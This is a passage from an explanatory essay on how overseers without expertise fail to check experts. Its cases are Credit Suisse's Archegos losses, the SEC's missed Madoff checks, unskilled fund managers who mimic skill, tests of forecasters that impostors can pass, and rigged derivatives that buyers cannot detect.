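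The new committee discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no deadline for fixing any problems. Before it met again, software engineers worked out that the margin rules already in force for Archegos's ordinary share loans would require another $3 billion if applied to its swaps. The investigators found no evidence that the head of the margin team passed this figure on to the credit department. He had an analyst prepare a less demanding proposal, for about $1.3 billion, which Archegos ignored. On 8 March 2021 the committee heard that Archegos's positions were four times the size of the next largest client's. It decided to ask for $250 million if the talks made no progress within about a week. Nobody who attended could later recall where that figure came from, and the bank never collected the money.

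Between 11 and 19 March, Credit Suisse instead paid Archegos $2.4 billion. Archegos was entitled to withdraw these gains, but the bank had the right to demand more initial margin on three days' notice. Its business managers had cited that right as a reason to feel safe, yet they considered it a "nuclear" option that would end the relationship. When the credit department suggested asking for $1 billion in February, the managers objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Archegos said that month that it had $6.6 billion in free cash and spare margin. If that was true, it could have paid. Another $3 billion in margin would have covered more than half of the bank's eventual loss.

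Credit Suisse's report gives other reasons for the inaction. The two heads of the division each said that American swaps were not their responsibility. Experienced risk staff had left, and the bank had replaced them with junior people. Risk committees looked at figures four to six weeks old. The chief executive of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of 24 March. The directors' papers had mentioned Archegos once, in December 2020, on page 47 of an appendix. The investigation largely cleared the board of having known. The board had commissioned that investigation, but the single mention in the papers is at least consistent with the finding.

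The investigators concluded that nobody at the bank fully appreciated the risk. Anyone there could have explained how the strategy, a large bet on a few shares, might fail. But they seem to have missed how little protection the bank had left, even though they could see it every week from the breached limits. Bloomberg reported that Credit Suisse removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay.

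Other banks lost less than Credit Suisse on Archegos. Nomura lost about $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley about $1 billion and UBS $774 million, while Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses. Archegos had told Credit Suisse that its other lenders required higher margins and adjusted them as its positions changed, which probably explains part of the difference. Selling quickly may also have helped, since Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank declined to join an agreement to sell slowly, while Credit Suisse, Nomura and UBS signed one. But Morgan Stanley also declined and still lost about $1 billion.

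### Disclosure rules in 2026

In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares generally has to report it publicly. But Archegos held swaps, which gave it the gains and losses on shares its banks owned rather than the shares themselves. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed Rule 10B-1, which would have required anyone whose swaps on securities exceeded a threshold to disclose them promptly. The SEC adopted a companion rule against fraud and manipulation in such swaps in 2023, but withdrew the disclosure proposal in June 2025 (SEC, *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions*, 2025).

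On 9 July 2026 the SEC's staff confirmed that a standard cash-settled swap does not by itself make the investor a beneficial owner of the shares, including any the bank holds to cover the swap. The National Law Review's *SEC Staff Issues Helpful CFIs Clarifying Beneficial Ownership Implications* (2026) explains the exceptions. For example, an investor who uses the swap to direct how the bank votes its shares may count as an owner. An investor who wants only the gains and losses can still build a very large position through several banks without filing the report required of a shareholder.

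Public disclosure would have helped most with the part of the problem no single lender could solve, because every bank could have added up Archegos's positions and set its margin to allow for many sellers at once. It might have helped Credit Suisse less, since the bank already had two breached limits and an analyst's warning. Even without a disclosure rule, a bank willing to lose the customer can refuse to lend unless the borrower discloses its total positions, as the firms that turned LTCM away apparently did.

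## Madoff: examiners without options experience

Bernard Madoff sent his clients statements listing billions of dollars of shares he had never bought, whereas LTCM and Archegos really held the positions their lenders misjudged. He was well known in New York as a market maker, a dealer who is always ready to buy and sell shares. He also ran a much more secretive business investing other people's money, which was a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Madoff confessed in December 2008 and was sentenced to 150 years in prison. Prosecutors said he had cost investors at least $13 billion and possibly as much as $65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized*.

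The SEC had examined or investigated Madoff's business five times since 1992 without discovering the fraud. An investment professional in Boston, who had no power to demand records, had needed about four hours to conclude that Madoff's explanation of his profits was false.

### The strategy Madoff claimed to run

Madoff called his strategy a split-strike conversion. He said he bought 30 to 35 large American stocks that together tracked the S&P 100 index. He said he also bought put options on the index, which would pay him if it fell past a set price below its current level. To help pay for the puts, he claimed to sell call options at a price above the current level, which meant giving up any gain beyond that price.

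Suppose, for illustration, that the index stands at 100 and an investor owns $100 of shares that match it. The investor buys a put at 97 and sells a call at 103, each for $1, so the two prices cancel out. A month later the result is

result = change in the shares' value + payment received on the put − payment owed on the call

| Index after a month | Change in the shares | Received on the put | Owed on the call | Result |
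|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | −$15 | $12 | $0 | −$3 |
| 95 | −$5 | $2 | $0 | −$3 |
| 99 | −$1 | $0 | $0 | −$1 |
| 102 | +$2 | $0 | $0 | +$2 |
| 108 | +$8 | $0 | $5 | +$3 |

The investor can never lose or gain more than $3, but within that range the result follows the index. A put closer to 100 would reduce the largest possible loss but cost more, and to pay for it the investor would have to sell a call closer to 100 and give up more of the gain.

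Madoff's reported results did not follow the index. In August 1998 the S&P 500, a broader index that usually moves closely with the S&P 100, fell 14.58 percent, and he reported a gain of 0.30 percent. In January 2000 it fell 5.09 percent, and he reported a gain of 2.72 percent. To gain 2.72 percent in the example, the investor would have had to sell the call for $5.72 more than the put cost, but such a call would normally sell for a dollar or two. Dividends would not have made up the difference, since the S&P 100 yielded less than 1 percent a year.

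Madoff could have avoided losses in a falling market only by selling his shares before it fell, and investors believed he could do this. But in the 87 months from January 1993, the S&P 500 fell 26 times and Madoff reported only three losing months, so he would have had to avoid a loss in at least 23 of the 26. Someone who chose between shares and cash each month by tossing a coin would do that well about once in 23,000 attempts. Although good returns alone prove little about an investor's skill, a pattern that doesn't fit the strategy described can show that the returns did not come from it.

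### What Harry Markopolos worked out

Harry Markopolos, the Boston professional, knew this pattern well because his firm had sold a similar product. Its marketing department had asked him to copy Madoff's returns, and he could not. He told Congress that he suspected fraud within five minutes of reading the strategy and seeing a chart of returns rising in an almost straight line, and that he then spent about four hours on the mathematics (House Financial Services Committee, *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures*, 2009).

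Markopolos pointed out in his notes to the SEC, now among the agency's *Requested Files* (2001), that Madoff's returns had a correlation of only 0.06 with the S&P 500. A correlation of 1 means that two things move exactly in step, and 0 means their movements are unrelated. *Time* reported that Markopolos had expected about 0.5.

He also counted the options. Each S&P 100 contract covered 100 times the index, so

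contracts needed = value of the shares ÷ (100 × index level)

On 2 May 2000 the index closed at 776.75, and traders held 102,745 call contracts on the Chicago exchange. Markopolos thought Madoff was managing between $3 billion and $7 billion. Even at $3 billion, Madoff would have needed about 38,600 calls, more than a third of all that existed, and Markopolos was sure that other traders would have noticed anyone trading on that scale. Markopolos told Congress in 2009 that Madoff had been several times the size of the whole market. That claim is not supported by his early figures but fits the later years better. By 2005 he estimated the fund at $30 billion, which would have required almost four times as many calls as existed in May 2000.

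Some investors believed that Madoff's real advantage was seeing his brokerage customers' orders before other traders did. Markopolos treated this knowledge as a free option lasting a few minutes and priced it with the standard formula. On a $46 share, the option was worth about 3 cents if it lasted one minute and 12 cents if it lasted fifteen. He concluded that this was too little to explain gains of 1 to 1.5 percent a month for seven years.

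Recognizing several of Madoff's warning signs required no knowledge of options. When one large investor asked to send in outside accountants, Madoff's firm replied that only his brother could audit the performance. Madoff's own brokerage also produced the trade records that investors used to check his trades.

Markopolos was fairly careful not to overstate his certainty. In 2001 he wrote that he had "no hard evidence of fraud", and that the returns might be real but come from something other than the advertised strategy. By late 2005 he had listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely", though he still saw a slight chance that Madoff was trading ahead of his customers' orders.

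### What SEC staff asked and believed

After Madoff confessed, the SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, searched about 3.7 million e-mails and questioned 122 people. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), he counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008. The first concerned an associate of Madoff's who promised customers "100%" safe investments and placed all their money with Madoff. Markopolos sent the second in three versions. The third came from a hedge fund manager in 2003, and the fourth was a set of internal e-mails that examiners found at another investment firm in 2004. One explained step by step why Madoff could not be trading the options he claimed. An anonymous investor and a "concerned citizen" sent the other two.

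The SEC's Washington and New York offices opened examinations in response to the third and fourth complaints. Neither office knew about the other's examination until Madoff told the New York team about Washington's. Both concentrated on front-running, in which a broker who knows a customer is about to place a large order trades first to profit from the price change. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), written by outside consultants, reports that the Washington team chose front-running because that was its expertise. The choice had some basis, since Markopolos also thought front-running was possible. But the hedge fund manager's complaint had not explicitly mentioned it, and some of the Washington team said they had never seen that complaint.

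Neither team had a branch chief, the supervisor who normally guides an examination. One team consisted entirely of lawyers with little experience of trading shares or options, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*, and examiners described the job as "trial by fire". Managers moved the Washington team to another project in 2004, and it never finished the Madoff examination.

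The New York examiners spent two and a half to three months at Madoff's office in 2005. They caught him changing his count of advisory clients from none to four to "closer to 15". When they asked about options, he said he had stopped using them in January 2004. This contradicted the complaint, and it should have made his results harder to believe, because without puts nothing would have limited his losses when the market fell. The examiners accepted his answer and did not pursue the options further. They found no front-running, and one of them noted that Madoff's timing was "excellent" and guessed that he had good information about orders in Europe. A supervisor later admitted that they never found out why he was making those returns.

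The examiners were still confident enough to dismiss Markopolos, who could explain what Madoff was doing. When his 2005 complaint arrived, one of them said he had been "a bit spooked" by the warning of a Ponzi scheme but felt much better after reading the analysis. Lamore (2005), in *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting*, told colleagues that Markopolos wanted to make money from uncovering a fraud and "doesn't have the detailed understanding of Madoff's operations that we do". His supervisor agreed that a Ponzi scheme was unlikely, but conceded that there was "still a little mystery as to what Madoff does". Markopolos had asked about a reward, and Goldman's novice may reasonably consider an expert's interests, but Madoff had far more to gain from being believed.

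In 2006 the SEC's enforcement lawyers opened an investigation based on Markopolos's complaint. In testimony published by the SEC, one of them said the New York examiner had told her that his team had focused on front-running. She therefore had reason to think that nobody had yet tested for a Ponzi scheme. The lawyers spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors' funds had made adequate disclosures. Madoff told them that his returns came from his "gut feel" for the market. A branch chief took what Time calls an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and declined to pick up the thick file he offered.

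Madoff then used the examinations to reassure hesitant investors. Kotz found that they took comfort from learning that the SEC had looked at him and found no fraud. Approval from an overseer who has not checked anything is very weak evidence, but investors had no way of knowing that the SEC's approval was of this kind.

### The check that would have exposed him

Kotz's consultants said the most critical step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme is to confirm the trades with an independent third party. For American shares, the obvious third party was the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which records how many shares each brokerage holds. Because Madoff acted as custodian for his clients, any American shares he had bought for them should have appeared in his account there.

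The consultants made the comparison themselves for 26 January 2005, using 14 large companies. According to Madoff's trade confirmations, one client fund, Fairfield Sentry, held 35,682,300 shares in those companies. DTC's records showed only 90,200 in his firm's account, most of which probably belonged to the market-making business. Trading data showed a similar gap on 14 March 2005, when the statements of two funds run by another client, Kingate, listed 1,643,600 Oracle shares bought and sold, but Madoff's firm reported trading only about 136,850 in total.

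SEC staff came close to this evidence in each of the main inquiries:

| Inquiry | Independent evidence within reach | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | DTC's records of Madoff's holdings | Obtained the records from Madoff instead of DTC |
| Washington examination, 2004 | Trading data from NASD, the brokerage industry's own regulator | Drafted a request but never sent it |
| New York examination, 2005 | Barclays, which Madoff said cleared his London trades | Learned that his account there had no recent activity, and did not contact the British affiliate that Barclays mentioned |
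| Enforcement investigation, 2006 | NASD's report that Madoff held no options on a given date, and his DTC account number | Did not follow up either |

Madoff gave the investigators the DTC account number when he testified in May 2006. According to Insurance Journal (2009), he later said he had thought it was "game over" and was "astonished" that nobody called. After the scheme collapsed, an enforcement lawyer testified that confirming the fraud took a few days and "a phone call to DTC".

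The check had limits. Madoff's statements often showed clients' money entirely in US Treasury bills, especially at the end of a reporting period. Institutions outside the SEC's authority can hold those bills, so the consultants thought it would have been difficult to establish the total. So an examiner had to ask about shares, on a date when the statements listed some. Madoff also said he traded in Europe before American markets opened, and ruling that out would have required help from foreign regulators or knowing how few American shares traded there at that hour.

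### Options knowledge or a routine check?

Markopolos has argued for both explanations of the SEC's failure. He told Congress that perhaps one of the agency's 3,500 employees understood a split-strike conversion, and that a team of lawyers sent to examine derivatives would not find a fraud. *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress* reports that in the same testimony he also listed checks that required hardly any mathematics. Staff could have asked options traders in Chicago whether they had ever dealt with Madoff. They could also have asked to meet Madoff's derivatives traders, and would have found that he had none.

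The New York examination is hard to square with the view that examiners mainly lacked options knowledge. The SEC had delayed it considerably to get an examiner with options experience. In testimony to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009), a member of that team said he had traded shares and options for several years before joining the agency. He described telephoning a broker, agreeing on a price, and passing the ticket to a back office that processed the trade. This experience was useful, but it did not include finding out who held the shares afterwards.

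That second kind of knowledge was available elsewhere in the SEC. Managers acknowledged that the staff who examined investment advisers would have known to verify custody by finding out who held the clients' assets, but nobody brought them in. The examiners' most damaging gap in knowledge seems to have been about custody and settlement, the procedures by which shares and money change hands after a trade. An examiner could learn enough about both to call DTC without being able to price an option.

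Options expertise on the team did not catch Madoff, but an existence check probably would have. Staff thought of such a check more than once, but nobody completed one, for reasons that in some cases had little to do with understanding his strategy. The New York examiners wanted to visit the funds that invested with Madoff, and their supervisor refused, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money. Staff were also used to deferring to Madoff, who had served on SEC advisory committees.

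Other reasons seem to result from not understanding the strategy. A front-runner makes real trades, so examiners who suspected front-running had no particular reason to ask whether the trades existed. They might have asked if, like Markopolos, they had seen that the reported returns were nearly impossible for the strategy. Senator Christopher Dodd put it harshly in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission’s Failure* (2010), saying that supervisors had told their offices to look only for types of fraud they understood.

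The investigators also missed the significance of evidence they did receive. NASD's report that Madoff held no options on a certain date was close to proof that he was not running the strategy his clients were paying for, unless he had really abandoned options or was trading them privately. Someone who knew what the options were for would have demanded an explanation. The investigators' failure to do so is a reason to doubt Kotz's confidence that completing any of these requests would have uncovered the scheme. The consultants wrote more cautiously that the data would "likely" have led to discovery after further inquiry, but staff had already received two suspicious replies and had not inquired further.

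Ignorance also led examiners to overestimate the work a check required. The Washington team said it did not send its letter to NASD because the data would take too long to review. But an examiner who knew which records to request could have compared a client's statement with DTC's figures for a few companies on a single day. Embarrassment may also have contributed. According to FindLaw, Markopolos thought Madoff chose the strategy because most people would not understand it and would be ashamed to say so. This is a guess about Madoff's motives, though it resembles Leeson's claim about his managers at Barings.

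Private investors, unlike the examiners, had no legal right to DTC's records or to the trading data. They could still ask whether the returns were plausible, and Kotz found that many private firms did so and decided it was unwise to invest with Madoff. Investors could also refuse to invest with anyone who acted as his own custodian.

### What the SEC changed

The SEC's examinations office accepted all 37 of the consultants' recommendations. One required examiners to verify a sample of trades or balances with independent parties whenever there were specific allegations of fraud. Others called for direct access to trading databases, training in how trades settle, and professional certification for half of the examination staff within three years. By July 2009 the office was training more than 300 of its staff as fraud examiners and had begun to look more closely at advisers whose affiliates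 held their clients' assets. Mary Schapiro, the new chair, also recruited examiners with more expertise. Markopolos (2009), in *Written Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, supported the agency's reforms but wanted it to go further by hiring people with over ten years' industry experience.

In December 2009 the SEC also tightened its custody rule, which applies to investment advisers who hold or control clients' money. Many of these advisers must now have an independent accountant verify the assets once a year, on a date the adviser does not know in advance. Advisers who keep the assets themselves or with an affiliate, as Madoff did, must use an accountant registered with the US audit regulator and obtain a report on their internal controls. The surprise date makes it harder to prepare for the check the way Leeson did, by clearing his secret account at the end of each month. The accountant must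 make the check even if no one suspects the adviser or understands the strategy.

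## What past returns can prove

An accountant who arrives unannounced can find out whether a fund's assets exist, but the investor must still judge the manager's skill, often from past results alone. Goldman thought a track record might be the novice's best evidence. Madoff's record was enough to show that his story was false, but showing that a manager has skill takes much more evidence.

In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) proved that a manager with no skill has a good chance of matching a skilled manager's record for years, without knowing how the skilled manager does it. At the time, nearly 10,000 hedge funds managed over $2 trillion, and many showed investors only their audited gains and losses, not their positions.

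### Ten percent a year without skill

Suppose a fund holds $100 in government bonds, and its manager wants to beat the bonds by 10 percent. The manager picks an event with a 1 in 11 chance, such as a share index ending the week below a certain level, and sells contracts that each pay the buyer $1 if the event happens. At fair odds, each contract sells for one eleventh of a dollar, or about 9 cents. The manager sells 110 of them and collects $10. The fund now has $110, exactly enough to pay every buyer.

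Ten times out of eleven, the event does not happen and the fund gains 10 percent. Otherwise the fund pays out $110 and has nothing left. On average it ends with 10/11 × $110 = $100, so the manager has added no value. This is the same bet the flood insurer made, except that this manager charges a fair price. If the manager repeats it every year, the chance of five years in a row without a loss is (10/11)⁵, or 62 percent.

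The target can change from year to year. If x is 1 plus the year's return above the benchmark (1.10 in the example), then over T years

chance that an unskilled manager produces the record ≥ 1 ÷ (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

The product is the fund's value divided by what the same money would be worth if left in the benchmark. A fair bet that doubles your money must fail half the time, and one that triples it must fail two times in three. The formula gives a minimum because some options sell for slightly more than the true odds justify, which improves the seller's chances.

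| Reported return above the benchmark each year | Chance of 5 unbroken years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

So a long record of large gains is some evidence of skill, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose an investor thinks a manager is equally likely to be skilled or a mimic, and that a skilled manager would certainly beat the benchmark by 10 percent every year. After ten such years, the investor should be 72 percent confident that the manager is skilled. Reaching 95 percent would take 31 years. If only one manager in ten is skilled, the investor should be only 22 percent confident after ten such years. These figures overstate how much a record proves, because real skilled managers have bad years.

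Foster and Young point out that the manager does not have to be dishonest. Someone who sincerely believes they can outsmart the market may take the same risks, and the investors lose just as much money.

Luck makes the problem worse, because investors look for the best record. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculated that if 30 funds have no skill, the best of them will still appear to have beaten the safe rate by about two standard deviations, on average. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) makes a similar point about start-up investing, where a few enormous successes produce much of the total return, so some investors will have superb records by chance.

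### Why changing the manager's pay does not help

Investors who cannot identify the mimics might want a contract that only a skilled manager would sign, but common hedge fund terms also reward mimics. Hedge fund managers commonly charge 2 percent of the fund each year plus 20 percent of any profit above a benchmark. On those terms, a skilled manager who starts with $100 million and beats a 5 percent bond by 10 percent a year earns over $80 million in ten years, while a mimic can expect more than $40 million.

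An earlier draft by Foster and Young describes a manager called Oz, who runs a $100 million fund this way and accepts a 10 percent risk of ruin each year. Oz has a 59 percent chance of closing the fund after five years without being found out, and he expects to earn over $19 million. If the fund crashes, he can start another under a new name.

Many contracts already pay the bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak. This rule does not deter a mimic, whose fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund does not deter a mimic either, because the bets are fair. On average, the mimic loses nothing on that investment and still collects fees.

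Suppose instead that the manager has to wait ten years for the bonus. The mimic has only a 38.6 percent chance of lasting that long, but a mimic who does will have a fund of $352 million and a bonus of $43.3 million. Foster and Young give $43.3 million as the expected bonus, but their formula omits the chance of a crash, which lowers the expected bonus to about $16.7 million. The delay costs the mimic a good deal, but a manager with no skill can still expect a large bonus on top of the annual fees.

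Penalties are the most promising idea in theory. Suppose the manager must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund crashes within five years. The mimic has a 38 percent chance of losing the deposit, for an expected loss of about $3.8 million, and a 62 percent chance of collecting the fee. The deal is therefore worth taking if the fee is more than about $6.1 million.

A deposit large enough to deter the mimic also deters a skilled manager, who would not lose the money but could not invest it either. Over five years, the skilled manager could have turned that $10 million into $16.1 million, compared with leaving it in bonds, and so also needs a fee of more than about $6.1 million.

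This argument assumes that the skilled manager could earn the same return on the deposit without any investors. Many trading strategies stop working beyond a certain size, so a manager who had reached that size would give up less by leaving money in escrow. The argument also assumes that mimics care only about their average earnings. Foster and Young reply that a cautious mimic can run several funds under separate names, with independent bets, and earn something close to the average. That would reduce the financial risk but might not reassure a mimic who feared disgrace or prison.

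The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), extends the conclusion to clawbacks, which make managers return past bonuses. No pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers on returns alone, although deferral and clawbacks can work if investors also see the positions and strategies. Foster and Young add that some ways of measuring performance, unlike pay schemes, cannot be manipulated. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* is more hopeful about pay and proposes contracts meant to remove the incentive to fake skill.

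### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo had already tried a similar scheme on real market prices. He imagined a fund called Capital Decimation Partners that started with $10 million, and calculated how it would have done from January 1992 to December 1999.

| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total return over eight years | 2,721% | 367% |
| Average month | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
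| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |

The fund only sold put options on the S&P 500. The puts lasted up to three months and paid the buyer if the index fell more than about 7 percent. Unlike Foster and Young's mimic, the fund did not keep enough money to pay every buyer in full, which increased both its gains and its risks.

In August and September 1998, when LTCM was collapsing, Lo's fund lost 18.3 and then 16.2 percent. It gained 27.0 percent in October and 22.8 percent in November, and finished the year up 87.3 percent. This recovery did not prove that the fund could survive a crisis, although an investor could easily have taken it as proof. The index's worst month in those eight years was a fall of 8.9 percent, whereas in October 1987 it had fallen about 20 percent in a single day.

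Waiting for more data is hopeless. Suppose a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, and an investor wants to estimate that chance from the record, with a standard error of one percentage point. The number of years needed is

years = p × (1 − p) ÷ (standard error)² = 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² = 475

### What the positions would add

Anyone who knows what a put is could see from Capital Decimation Partners' books that its profit came from selling puts. Foster and Young's mimic is harder to catch, because its options can expire within a day and the fund can hold ordinary bonds for the rest of the year. A year-end report of its positions would show only the bonds, much as Leeson's secret account showed a balance of zero.

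Lo's second imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, is even harder to check. It owns no options. It trades 500 securities, and Lo prints its weekly holdings in one of them, which he calls XYZ. In one week XYZ fell from $40.25 to $36.50, and the fund increased its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. When the price recovered, the fund sold. The trades look like those of a manager who buys shares when they are cheap.

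The trades follow a formula that produces the same gains and losses as selling a two-year put on 10 million shares at $25. The fund begins with less than $300,000 of XYZ, but the formula requires it to keep buying as the price falls. If XYZ ends at $15, the fund will have lost roughly $100 million on this one security. An auditor could confirm every share the fund holds and still miss this risk, because it comes from trades the fund has not made yet.

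An investor with full position reports could find the risk by asking what the fund would own, and how much it would have lost, if XYZ fell to $30, then $25, then $15. This takes some knowledge of the field, but an investor who doesn't know the formula can still ask the manager for the answers and check later trades against them. Lo wanted better tools that would reveal a fund's risks without giving away its strategy. Foster and Young also recommended giving investors more precise and verifiable information about risk. In their earlier draft, they warned that it is extremely hard to design a risk measure that a manager cannot evade with derivatives.

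### Forecasts that an ignorant expert can get past any test

Profits are a crude way to judge a manager, and an overseer might do better to ask for forecasts. Someone who states the chance of rain every day for ten years gives a tester thousands of predictions to compare with the weather. With that many predictions, an impostor would surely make errors that the tester could detect.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with an easy test, which checks whether the average forecast matches the share of days on which it rained. An impostor can pass it by keeping a running total of forecasts minus rainy days. The impostor forecasts a 50 percent chance of rain when the total is zero, 100 percent when it is negative, and 0 percent when it is positive. If it rains on the first day, the total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The next forecast is 100 percent, so the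 total stays at −0.5 if it rains again and rises to 0.5 if it doesn't. The total is never more than 0.5 from zero, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual share of rainy days, whatever the weather.

A tester might then demand calibration, meaning that it rains on about 30 percent of the days when the forecast was 30 percent, and likewise for other forecasts. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that an impostor can pass that test too. Alvaro Sandroni proved a general result in 2003, which *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) restates. If a test of limited length is likely to pass a real expert, someone who knows nothing can choose forecasts that are also likely to pass, whatever happens. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests with no fixed end.

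Their theorem assumes that the tester uses only the forecasts made so far and the events that have happened, that a real expert is likely to pass no matter what process produces the weather, and that the forecaster knows the test. Under these assumptions, if a real expert would pass with a probability of at least 95 percent, an impostor can bring their own probability of passing as close to 95 percent as they like by choosing forecasts partly at random.

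The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature, an opponent that chooses the weather to make the forecaster fail. If Nature had to reveal the probabilities it was using, the forecaster could report them and pass at least 95 percent of the time. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both can randomise, a player who moves first can do as well as one who moves second. So the forecaster must also have a strategy that passes at least 95 percent of the time without knowing Nature's choice.

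Olszewski and Sandroni's conclusion about contracts resembles Foster and Young's. Suppose a contract pays a forecaster now and punishes the forecaster if the test later rejects the forecasts. An impostor will accept any such contract that a real expert would accept, however small the payment and however harsh the punishment, even if the impostor judges the contract by its worst case.

The theorem shows that a winning strategy exists, but not how to find one in practice. Finding one might take more computing power than any impostor has. The theorem matters most for forecasts that state probabilities, since no single day's weather can contradict a 70 percent chance of rain. In Goldman's eclipse example, by contrast, a forecaster who names the wrong day has plainly failed.

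### Ways around the theorem

A tester can avoid this result by dropping one of the assumptions behind it. The simplest way is to keep the test secret, since no strategy can pass every reasonable test at once. Auditors do something similar when they don't announce the date of an audit.

Another approach is to demand the whole theory in advance, including forecasts for events that may never happen. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that a test can then pass real experts and resist impostors. The closest equivalent for a fund would be to ask, before the year begins, how it would do if the market rose, stood still or fell by a third. But some real experts cannot answer such questions because they don't know what they will think until they have seen more data.

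The tester may also know something about the process. Sandroni and Shmaya consider processes where the order of the days doesn't matter, as with repeated tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. A test can then expose an impostor, but only with an infinite record. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012) ask the expert to name a date by which they will have learned enough to predict future frequencies precisely. If the expert's theory can be learned from data, as standard statistical models can, a real expert passes this test and an impostor cannot manipulate it.

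Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, lets the tester use her own beliefs. She starts with some idea of how the weather might work, updates it every day, and makes her own forecast. Each day she calculates

ratio = probability the expert gave to what happened ÷ probability the tester gave to it

and multiplies all the ratios together. Suppose she always says 50 percent and the expert always says 80 percent. A rainy day gives a ratio of 1.6 and a dry day 0.4. If it really rains on 80 percent of days, ten typical days bring the score to about 6.9. If it rains on half of them, every pair of one rainy and one dry day multiplies the score by 0.64, and it shrinks towards zero.

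To pass, the expert must finish with a score above 1. But an impostor could make bold forecasts until a lucky streak put the score above 1, and then copy the tester forever. Stewart therefore also requires the expert's forecasts to keep differing from the tester's by enough that the sum of squared differences grows without limit.

An impostor then has no chance of passing, judged by the tester's own beliefs. A real expert fails only if the tester's own forecasts quickly approach the true probabilities, in which case she hardly needs an expert. The test requires an endless record, and its guarantee depends on how accurate her beliefs are. The guarantee also fails if those beliefs are too simple. If she is sure that one of two theories is true and thinks them equally likely, an impostor who picks one has a 50% chance of being right.

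### Two experts, or two impostors

An overseer with no beliefs of their own could bring in another forecaster. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test based on reputation can identify which one. The tester needs no knowledge of the process and can make the test as accurate as they like within a fixed, finite time. Planning for the test no longer protects an impostor, because the real expert's forecasts will keep fitting the data better.

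*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) checks whether each expert is calibrated given what the others predicted. For example, if one expert says 30 percent on days when the other says 60, it should rain on about 30 percent of those days for the first expert to pass. A real expert is certain to pass, whatever the others do. As Stewart explains, an impostor tested alongside a real expert can pass only if the impostor's forecasts end up close to the real expert's.

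This result is much more encouraging than the single-expert theorem, and it gives some support to Goldman's case for comparing experts. It is also relevant to experiments in which people judge a debate between two AI advisers, though those judges hear arguments about one question rather than a long series of forecasts.

But the tester has to know that one of the experts is real. *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009) considers what happens if none of them is. It assumes that the test is unlikely to reject the true probabilities, and that each expert must announce all their forecasts in advance. Two impostors can then produce false forecasts independently, and both are likely to pass whatever happens. So an overseer can use a comparative test to choose between two experts, such as two fund managers, but passing it does not prove that either of them knows anything.

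### Contracts that are too hard to check

So far the overseer has lacked information. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2010), Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge describe a buyer who can read the whole contract and still cannot tell whether the seller has rigged it. The contract is a derivative that bundles many loans or other assets and stops paying if too many of them fail.

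Suppose a bank sells 1,000 derivatives, each based on 100 assets from a pool of 1,000. The bank knows that 100 of the assets are lemons, which are much more likely to fail than the rest, but buyers don't know which ones. If the bank fills the derivatives at random, each contains about 10 lemons. A dishonest bank instead chooses 50 of the derivatives and puts about 20 lemons in each.

Buyers can see which assets are in which derivative, and could look for signs that some assets appear together too often. But each lemon would appear in about 100 derivatives anyway, and the rigging adds only about five more, which is well within ordinary variation. There are more than 10⁸⁴ possible groups of 50 derivatives, too many to check.

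The conclusion holds only if no much faster method exists. If we draw a line from each derivative to each of its assets, rigging creates a cluster, which is a group of derivatives and a group of assets with unusually many lines between them. Arora and his colleagues assume that, when the cluster is not too dense, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random network containing one from an entirely random network. Computer scientists call this the planted dense subgraph problem. If the seller rigs the derivatives too heavily, the assumption no longer applies, because simple counts will reveal the cluster.

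The assumption is an unproven conjecture, and proving it would also prove that P does not equal NP, roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The proof would have to show that rigging is hard to detect in networks that are otherwise random, not just in the hardest cases. A fast algorithm for detecting it in those networks would give buyers the check they lack. Until they have one, buyers can avoid relying on the seller's choices, for instance by insisting that someone else randomly assign the assets to the derivatives.

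## JPMorgan, 2012: supervision by risk figures and limits

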